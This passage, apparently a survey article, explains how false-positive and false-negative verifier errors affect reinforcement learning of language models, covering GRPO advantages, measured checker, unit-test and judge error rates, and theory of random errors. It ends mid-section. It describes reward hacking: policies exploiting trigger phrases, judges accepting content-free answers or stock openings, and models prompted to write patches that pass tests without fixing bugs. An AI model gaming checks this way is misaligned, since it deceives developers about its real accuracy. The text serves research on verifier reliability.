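# False-positive and false-negative verifier errors in reinforcement learning of language models

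## What does a verifier do in training, and what are its two errors?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem, an automatic verifier marks the attempt 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like those marked 1 become more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of tests often already exists. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the term, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized the method.

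The verifier replaced the less dependable reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score responses. Models in training tend to find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* cites this as its reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. A rule that compares two numbers looks much harder to fool, but verifiers still make mistakes, and the training algorithm usually has no other information about which responses are right.

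### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of that response. Training changes these probabilities.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into sampling, scoring, normalization and update. The policy first writes a group of responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Because the policy samples its tokens at random, the rollouts differ, and on a problem of medium difficulty some are right and some are wrong. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).

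Normalization turns rewards into advantages, which say how each rollout did compared with its group. The usual rule comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the rollout's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a wrong step in an accepted solution as much as the correct steps. Most implementations also clip the update to limit how far it can move the policy, and many add a KL penalty for moving away from the model that training started from.

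With rewards of 0 and 1, if the verifier accepts k rollouts out of G, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)). GRPO therefore reinforces each accepted rollout more strongly when fewer are accepted. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the same expressions in terms of the probability of success. The accepted rollouts are the correct ones only if the verifier made no mistakes.

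### Answer checkers, unit tests and model judges

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline for an earlier DeepSeek model that used all three common families of verifier: answer checkers, unit tests and model judges. For certain maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a rule-based answer checker could find it and compare it with the known result. For problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, the pipeline compiled the model's program and ran it on unit tests. Where the reference answer was free-form text, a model judge, which is itself a language model, decided whether the response matched it.

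The report recommends rules wherever they apply, on the ground that they resist manipulation. But rules don't work for every task. For example, two essays can make the same point without sharing a sentence, and no existing string comparison can detect that.

### False positives and false negatives

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that answers 12/36 where the answer key has 1/3. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives a more advanced example, in which a checker that compares strings might reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has the equivalent expression (6 − e²)/(6e²).

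A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. Unit tests allow false positives because they try a program on only a few inputs. Suppose the task is to recognize prime numbers and the tests are 7, 10 and 13. A program that answers "prime" whenever a number is odd, and "not prime" otherwise, passes all three but is wrong about 9. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems on which Plesner and colleagues trained their models, has three tests per problem. Model judges have a different weakness, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) mentions some that accept a wrong solution merely because it contains a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step."

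Both definitions depend on a standard of correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that this standard is itself a choice. Usually, only the final answer has to be correct. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through a wrong argument becomes a false positive, even though the verifier's code has not changed.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Because the FPR is measured over incorrect responses, a verifier with a low FPR can still accept many wrong responses relative to correct ones when the policy rarely succeeds. For example, if the policy solves a problem once in fifty attempts, about 2 of every 100 responses are correct and 98 are incorrect. A verifier with an FPR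 of 2% accepts about 2 of those 98, so about half of the responses it accepts are wrong, even if it never rejects a correct one. On an easier problem, nearly all the responses the same verifier accepts would be correct.

A single number combines the two rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Youden's index, J, is the share of correct responses a verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect responses it accepts. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20% accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.7. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones. Much of the theory of random verifier errors depends on J. But J weights the two error rates equally, so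 a verifier that wrongly rejects 30% of correct responses and one that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect responses both have J = 0.7, if neither makes the other error.

Notation varies between papers. Rad and colleagues write δ_FP and δ_FN for the false-positive and false-negative rates. El Mansouri and colleagues write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the same rates, as do Gupta and Joshi. Cai and colleagues write ρ₀ for the false-positive rate and ρ₁ for the false-negative rate, where the subscript is the reward the response deserved. They use J for the training objective.

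### A group of eight

To see how a single verifier error changes an update, suppose as a baseline that a verifier correctly scores a group of eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

If the verifier rejects one of the two correct rollouts, the mean reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The correct rollout that the verifier still accepts gets an advantage of +2.65, so the update encourages it more strongly than before. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so the update mildly discourages a correct response.

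A single verifier error does more harm on hard prompts. Suppose only one of the eight rollouts is correct and the verifier rejects it. Every reward is then 0 and equals the group mean. The advantage formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations set the advantages to zero, and the policy learns nothing from its correct answer. Suppose instead that all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one. That wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, while the seven other wrong answers get −0.38 each.

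| Rollouts in the group | Verifier's error | Advantage of accepted rollouts | Advantage of rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | rejects one correct | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | accepts one wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | rejects the correct one | none accepted | 0 (no update) |
| 8 wrong | accepts one | +2.65 | −0.38 |
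| 8 correct | rejects one | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The examples show that the damage from one verifier error depends heavily on the rest of the group. The hard prompts alone don't establish a general asymmetry between false positives and false negatives, because the last row shows the reverse case. On a prompt that the policy always solves, one false negative gives a correct answer an advantage of −2.65, the largest downward push possible. If the verifier swapped all its marks, every advantage would change sign and keep its size.

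The largest push on one response does not mean the largest update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards the update from a group equals σ times the difference between two average directions, one that raises the probability of the accepted rollouts and one that raises the probability of the rejected ones. σ is 0.33 when the verifier accepts one rollout of eight, and it peaks at 0.5 when the verifier accepts four. When the only accepted rollout is a false positive, the update is therefore fairly modest, but its positive part comes entirely from a wrong answer.

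The numbers also depend on the group size and on whether the algorithm divides by σ. With that division, the lone accepted response in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is +7.9 in a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division. In a group of eight, it gives a lone accepted response +0.875 and each of two accepted responses +0.75, so most of the extra weight on rare successes comes from dividing by σ.

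Even with a perfect verifier, all the rewards in a group are often the same. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, based on measured solve rates for about 216,000 maths problems. *DAPO* (2025), another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If every answer in a group is wrong but the verifier accepts one of them, the group passes this filter. For a prompt that the policy can never solve, with an FPR of 1% and independent errors across rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight would contain at least one false positive.

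### Random and systematic errors

Over thousands of updates, it matters a great deal which wrong answers the verifier accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these false positives as follows.

The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. Experimenters produce random errors by taking a reliable verifier and flipping its marks with a fixed probability. The FPR and FNR then stay constant throughout training, because nothing else about the response affects the chance of a flip. Cai and colleagues build their theory on this assumption but acknowledge that real verifiers can violate it, since a spurious phrase in a response may raise the chance of a false positive. El Mansouri and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by letting the rates differ between prompts.

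A systematic error recurs whenever the prompt or the response has a certain property. For example, an answer checker that cannot parse fractions rejects every correct fraction throughout training. If the property belongs to the response, it is called the error's trigger. Egashira and colleagues experimented with planted triggers such as a particular keyword, a formatting mark, or a numerical answer close to the right one. Systematic errors can make the FPR and FNR drift because the policy may learn to produce or avoid the trigger, so rates measured before training may not hold at the end.

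A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so exploitability depends on both the verifier and the policy. Suppose a judge approves any response that contains one particular forty-digit number. A policy that never writes the number gains nothing from this flaw. If the trigger is instead an ordinary opening phrase, the policy probably already writes it in some rollouts, and each wrong answer that earns a reward this way makes the phrase more probable in the next group.

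### Verifier reward and oracle reward

During training the developers watch a curve of the average reward that the verifier pays. Egashira and colleagues call this the verifier reward. The oracle reward is the average that a perfect verifier would have paid for the same responses, in other words the policy's true accuracy. At any moment the two obey a simple relation:

verifier reward = FPR + J × oracle reward

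With the earlier verifier, which has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, a policy that is right half of the time gets a verifier reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. Later in training, the verifier reward reaches 0.70. If the error rates stayed the same, the policy's accuracy rose from 50% to about 86%. But the reward would also reach 0.70 if accuracy and the FNR stayed the same and the FPR rose from 10% to 60%, so the verifier reward alone doesn't show which of these happened.

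In ordinary training nobody knows the oracle reward, since anyone who had a perfect verifier would train with it. Researchers therefore choose tasks that have a trustworthy check and deliberately add errors to it. Egashira and colleagues used decimal arithmetic. Plesner and colleagues used the MBPP tests as their error-free standard, though they warn that a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct on every input.

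Egashira and colleagues classify the damage from verifier errors by the shape of the oracle-reward curve. In a delay, the oracle reward rises late but ends near the level that clean training reaches. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls below that level, and in a collapse it falls. In their arithmetic experiments, systematic false negatives led to delays, while systematic false positives that the policy could exploit led to plateaus or collapses. The general claim is that rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning, whereas accepting incorrect ones can give the policy an exploit to learn. The advantage formula is symmetric between the two errors, so the claim must depend on how policies behave over many updates.

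## How often do math and code verifiers err, and in which direction?

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Model judges can lean toward either error, and some accept responses that contain no solution. Published percentages range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from studies using different denominators, such as correct responses, rejected responses or tasks.

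### Answer checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement for mathematics. The researchers collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets, and GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model.

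Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, or 1 − FNR. All three checkers in the study had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was only 86%, an FNR of 14%. Gupta and Joshi give the average recall in this study as 86% to 93%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets for the checkers, recall fell to 78%. On a set of general-science questions, the checker from the software company Hugging Face accepted only 47% of correct answers.

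A checker with 99% precision can still have an FPR above 1%, because the FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and a strong model produces few wrong answers. With 86% recall and 99% precision, the FPR is 0.9% if half of the answers are correct but 3.5% if 80% are. Even so, these checkers clearly reject correct answers at a higher rate than they accept wrong ones.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates what share of a verifier's rejections are wrong. The researchers sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems and ran Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. It rejected about 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required box. Two language models then re-marked these, and the researchers counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were false negatives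 by this test. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

This 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, but people often misread it. The abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all model responses. Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their text, but a figure in their paper shows it as the false-negative rate. That rate is a share of correct responses, so it also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted.

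Suppose the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts 50 of every 100 responses, it rejects the other 50, of which about 19 are correct. It has then rejected 19 of 69 correct responses, an FNR of about 28%. If it accepts 80 of every 100, about 8 of the 20 rejected responses are correct, and the FNR is about 9%. In general, if a is the share of responses that the checker accepts,

FNR = 0.385(1 − a) / [a + 0.385(1 − a)]

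Xu and colleagues' data include four responses to each of 250,000 problems, and the checker accepted at most about 774,000 of these million responses. Their numbers imply a false-negative rate of roughly 10% or more, consistent with the 14% that Huang and colleagues found for other checkers.

The errors also cluster by problem. The 87,000 false negatives fell on about 40,000 problems, so an affected problem had on average more than two of its four responses wrongly rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight rollouts in which checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (0 would mean that failures on the same prompt are unrelated), although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this. A checker with an average FNR of 10% can therefore work perfectly on many prompts but reject nearly every correct answer on some others.

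To find out which correct answers fail, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested the checkers on reference answers instead of model outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 of these answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or a final full stop. Because every rewrite is correct, any rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to label the answers. The four configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

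The two lowest figures come from the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings for how it extracts an answer. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names only the library omits settings that can change the error rate a lot. The four figures aren't fully comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting within its intended scope, which left between about 23,000 and 31,000 rewrites per checker.

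The checker that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites did not reject any of the others. It returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7% because it crashed or could not parse the expression. If a training pipeline gives such responses a reward of 0, the policy gets the same signal as from a false negative, but the engineer needs to fix a crash or parsing failure rather than an incorrect verdict.

Xin and Xu disagree about the main cause of false negatives. In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation account for 93% of the failures of Math-Verify in its default setting. Xu and colleagues rank language differences first (such as ordinary words in the answer or the key), then formatting, then notation (such as an interval where the key has an inequality). At least some of the disagreement comes from the samples, because about half of the rewrites Xin tested in this setting changed whitespace or punctuation,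 and models don't produce such changes in the same proportions. The rejection rate within that category is more informative than its share of failures. The default setting rejected 37% of answers that differed from the key only in whitespace or punctuation. Xin's figures show which forms a checker mishandles, but estimating how often this happens in training requires responses from the policy.

### Unit tests

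Researchers usually measure how many wrong programs a set of tests accepts by writing more tests and counting the accepted programs that now fail. Gupta and Joshi summarize two such expansions. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, Liu and colleagues enlarged the test suites 80-fold. The largest drop in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, ranged from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on k. For MBPP, which has three tests per problem, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model programs that a longer suite rejected.

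The MBPP figure overstates the FPR because the longer suite rejects some correct programs. When the researcher inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer suite, only about half were wrong, and the rest were false negatives from the longer suite. Any measurement of test errors has this problem, because it needs a more reliable standard, and for code that standard is usually just more tests.

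Larger software tasks leave more room for error. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source Python projects and uses each project's tests to judge the patch it submits. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The model saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the reference patch (the project developers' own fix). Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

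With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. An earlier version of the audit counted 14, which Gupta and Joshi still quote as 28.5%. On three of those 14, the only passing "exploits" turned out to be the real fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs. When Rajan hid the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see either, the rate was 32.0%. The tests were the same each time, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

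A bug can also have several valid fixes, so different behaviour isn't always wrong. Counting only tasks where the difference appears on an input described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The sample is small and covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

These are shares of tasks for which some wrong patch would pass the tests. They don't measure how often a policy would write such a patch. The tests for a hackable task may still reject 99 of 100 wrong patches, and a policy that never writes the remaining one has an FPR of zero on that task. To study patches that models actually submit, Rajan examined training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts, which were kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, from which they all differed.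 On inputs that the task describes, 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference, and a model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. The share judged wrong ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two reviews, and no person labelled any of the cases. In two other collections of accepted attempts, the same kind of check found rates of 5.4% and 2.3%.

The two ways of counting give very different rates on DeepSWE, another benchmark of software tasks. Rajan's attacker found an exploit on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But of 1,344 passing patches from the five best models whose patches were public, the reviews confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The second rate depends on the standard of proof. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Rajan also cites another audit, TestJack, which used different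 models, attempts and rules for confirming an error, and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE.

### Model judges

Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues of two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The judge was worse in both directions, but the difference was much larger for wrong answers accepted. Its J (1 − FPR − FNR) was about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

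Other judges look much stricter. Huang and colleagues gave several small language models the reference answers and tested them on answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accepted only 59% of the correct answers. Its precision was 0.79, and about 17% of the set was correct, which implies that it accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers. Most of its errors were therefore rejections of correct answers. The set is unusually hard because the checker's rules had already removed every correct answer that was easy to recognize.

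The low false-positive rate did not hold for more unusual inputs. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, tested 13 kinds of bogus answer on about 471 problems. When the "answer" only asserted that it was correct and had been checked, the same 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it 42.9% of the time, and a smaller judge from the Qwen2.5-Math family accepted it 77.9% of the time. Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of bogus answer in the published selection. The researchers suspect that text resembling an argument misleads judges that write out their reasoning.

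Large commercial models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, whereas GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The highest rate in any single case was 95.1%, and larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these responses.

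These are false-positive rates in the strict sense, because every content-free response is wrong. A policy that writes full solutions rarely produces such responses, but the rates still matter because some policies have collapsed onto content-free responses during training. A developer who measured only the 3% rate above would have missed the 42.9% rate.

### What each percentage counts

Converting these figures to a common scale usually requires a number the study doesn't report, such as the share of responses the verifier accepted. Even two genuine false-negative rates can differ because one study sampled a stronger model or harder problems.

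| Study | Published figure | A share of | Error rate it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 86% accepted | correct answers from one strong model | FNR of 14% |
| Xu and colleagues | 38.5% correct | responses the checker rejected | FNR of at least about 10% |
| Xin | 53.8% to 95.2% accepted | artificial rewrites of reference answers | none for real responses |
| Rajan | 22.4% hackable | tasks, for one attacker | none |
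| Rajan | 6.9% wrong | accepted patches that differ from the reference | none without the number of rejected patches |
| Cai and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report | 33.6% accepted, 16.2% rejected | wrong and correct answers respectively | FPR and FNR |
| Zhao and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report | 6.0% to 80.6% accepted | content-free responses | FPR on responses a policy may never write |

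The table's figures for maths checkers (38.5%) and software tests (22.4%) measure different things, so they don't show that maths checkers err more often. The direction of the errors is much better established than their size, since three different methods all show that answer checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers.

### What sets the direction of error

An answer checker accepts a response only if it can establish that the answer equals the reference answer, so it rejects correct answers that it fails to parse or match. A test suite accepts a program unless a test fails, which lets it accept incorrect programs whose bugs the tests miss. This difference in defaults explains most of the pattern in the audits, though a designer can reverse the default in either type of verifier. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier tests and who built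 it than on its type.

Answer checkers start to accept wrong answers when the designer loosens the matching rule. One rule-based checker in Xin's audit compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, presumably to forgive rounding, so 10,001 passes when the correct answer is 10,000. When Xin tested it with answers that were off by one, it accepted none when the reference was below 10,000 and every one that it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 cases overall, but that figure mostly reflects how many large numbers the sample contained. On counting problems with large answers, this checker accepts off-by-one errors that the other three checkers all rejected.

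Rules also accept wrong work if they check less than the task requires. Rajan took the reference outputs of 40 scientific computing tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran them through the real graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose other results were missing. Formal proof has a similar gap. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the problem its author intended.

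Test suites reject correct work when a test demands something that the task does not. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions. The share across the whole benchmark may be much lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. Rajan also found wrong patches that pass the benchmark's tests, so it errs in both directions.

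Language models often make this error when they write tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits from the audit, then ran each test on the reference patch, which by definition should pass. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the patch. The causes Rajan found included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behavior. If a developer had added these tests to the reward without checking them, many tasks would have become impossible to pass. After discarding the failures, Rajan could check the effect of 42 tests that a model judge had approved, and 16 of them accepted the exploit as well as the reference patch.

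Judges have no default verdict, so whether they more often accept wrong responses or reject correct ones depends on the model, the instructions and the inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues measured a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These rates depend on the threshold used to turn the model's score into a 0 or a 1. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The false-positive rate may also be higher on a policy's own mistakes, because the researchers created the wrong responses by artificial corruption, which may be easier to spot.

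The way checks are combined also affects which errors occur. A program must pass every unit test, so an extra test can only turn acceptances into rejections, which may remove false positives and may add false negatives. A second verifier that reviews only rejected answers has the opposite effect. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers the rules had rejected, recall rose by about 3 percentage points, while precision fell from above 99% to above 98%.

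### Why the rates drift

Almost all of these audits used a fixed set of responses, but a policy's responses change during training. The overall error rate is an average over different kinds of response, so it changes when their proportions change. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of correct answers that are plain numbers and 50% of correct answers that are algebraic expressions. If expressions make up 10% of the policy's correct answers, the false-negative rate is 6.8%. If the policy then learns to solve harder problems and expressions rise to 40% of its correct answers, the same checker's false-negative rate rises to 21.2%.

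Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker had lower recall on answers from strong reasoning models, about 0.92 on average, than on answers from weaker ones. They attribute the gap to problems that only strong models can solve and whose answers the checker's rules handle badly. The false-negative rate can therefore rise as a policy gets better at the task, even if the policy learns nothing about the verifier.

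A verifier's FPR can also rise as the model that writes the responses gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the FPR of a model verifier working without a reference answer rose this way from 32% to 83%. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct solutions. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

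Neither comparison followed a single policy through training, and Zhou and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning at all. Gupta and Joshi still treat drift during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that do have a reference answer. The FNR can also fall during training, because a policy that loses reward for an unusual format may stop using it.

Xu and colleagues measured errors during training by having models re-mark the rollouts. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were false negatives. Over 12 passes through the data, the share of training problems that had produced at least one false negative rose to 46.7% for one policy and 50.5% for another. They suggest that the policies were exploring answer formats that the checker did not recognize, but this share is cumulative and would have risen even at a constant error rate. The 20% is also likely too high for an ordinary training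 set, because they selected problems on which the checker accepted exactly one of four responses from a strong model. That selects for problems that are hard to solve, but probably also for some that are just hard to check.

A developer can track part of the drift directly. During training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected responses to a small language model and scale up the number it overturns. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 rollouts, and the small model reviews 40 of the 400 rejected ones and overturns 8. That implies about 80 false negatives among all the rejections and an FNR of 80/680, or about 12%. They average the estimate over recent steps so that it follows the policy. The estimate depends on the small model's accuracy, and it cannot detect a rising FPR because it treats every accepted response as correct.

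## What do random verifier errors do to training?

Random errors weaken the average update but do not change its direction, as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones (J above zero). In theory, the policy then takes longer to reach the same accuracy as it would without errors. In experiments with a fixed amount of training, the drop in accuracy has ranged from too small to measure to more than 30 percentage points.

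### How the signal shrinks

A correct response gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and an incorrect response gets one with probability FPR. The gap between these probabilities is J, so the average reward for a response is

expected reward = FPR + J × c

where c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The average reward of the whole group is FPR + J × s, where s is the share of correct responses in the group. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which leaves

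expected (reward − group mean) = J × (c − s)

The false-positive rate cancels because it raises every response's expected reward by the same amount. A perfect verifier would give c − s, so random errors multiply the expected signal by J.

If half of the responses in a group are correct, a perfect verifier would put the correct responses 0.5 above the group mean and the incorrect ones 0.5 below it. The verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% puts them 0.35 above and 0.35 below on average. The advantages in any single group may be badly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many groups because they are unrelated to anything else in the responses.

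For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the expected update shrinks by exactly J. GRPO does divide by it, and verifier errors change the standard deviation too. They derive a factor for this case:

J × σ_clean / σ_noisy

For the verifier above, the factor is 0.70 on a prompt the policy solves half the time, 0.56 on one it solves 10% of the time, and 0.47 on one it solves 90% of the time. GRPO normally strengthens the signal on prompts where nearly all the rewards are the same. Random errors make those rewards vary more, which removes much of that boost.

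Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues instead that GRPO's normalization cancels J exactly. Advantages don't change if every reward in a group grows by the same constant or by the same positive multiple, and random errors have just this effect on the expected rewards. The argument would work if the verifier paid every correct response 0.8 and every incorrect one 0.1. But it pays 0 or 1, and the errors add variance of their own. If a is the policy's accuracy, the algebra in El Mansouri and colleagues gives

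σ_noisy² = J² σ_clean² + a × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR(1 − FPR)

Dividing by σ_noisy would cancel J only if the last two terms were zero.

Hou's stronger argument is that Adam, the optimizer in his experiments, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a uniformly smaller gradient need not produce smaller steps. Plesner and colleagues also warn that scaling the gradient by J does not necessarily scale the step by J. But the random part of the gradient doesn't shrink with the signal, so noise makes up a larger share of each step.

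### Three regimes

Rad and colleagues turn the J factor into a prediction about a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. For small steps and large groups, they find that p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. J/σ is the average gap in advantage between a correct and an incorrect response. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the policy learns by contrasting right answers with wrong ones and needs to sample both. The other is there because the update shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer, and the same shift in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

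Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to move. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had.

A real policy can get a prompt right or wrong in several ways. When Rad and colleagues account for this, the speed of learning also depends on how concentrated the policy is on a few approaches, but the direction still depends only on J. When J is positive, the correct approach that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, even with a perfect verifier.

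### "Rate, not fate"

If J is positive, errors in the equation change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

The delay is longer than that when the target accuracy is high. Suppose both error rates are 25%, so that J = 0.5, and the policy starts at 20% accuracy on a prompt. Integrating the equation shows that noisy training takes 2.3 times as many steps as clean training to reach 90% accuracy, and 4.5 times as many to reach 99%. Near perfect accuracy, the standard deviation of clean rewards becomes very small, and dividing by it keeps the clean updates fairly strong. Verifier errors keep the standard deviation of noisy rewards larger, so the noisy updates are weaker.

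The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Errors are random.** If they are systematic, training can reinforce an exploit even when the average J is high.
- **The policy already solves the prompt sometimes.** At p = 1 the equation gives no movement at all, because the policy never samples a correct answer that training could reinforce.
- **Training can go on indefinitely**, without a KL penalty.
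- **Groups are large.** In small groups, chance differences between rollouts add random movement that shrinks with the square root of the group size. At J = 0 only this movement remains.

The equation also applies to each prompt separately, using that prompt's own J. A verifier with an average J of 0.7 could have J = 0.7 on every prompt, or J = 1 on 70% of prompts and J = 0 on the other 30%. In the second case, the policy gets no useful signal from that 30%, however long it trains, and can improve on those prompts only through what it learns from the others. Real verifiers are often closer to the second case because their failures cluster on particular prompts.

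### Does accuracy follow J?

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests marked each program, and the researchers flipped the marks at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unflipped marks.

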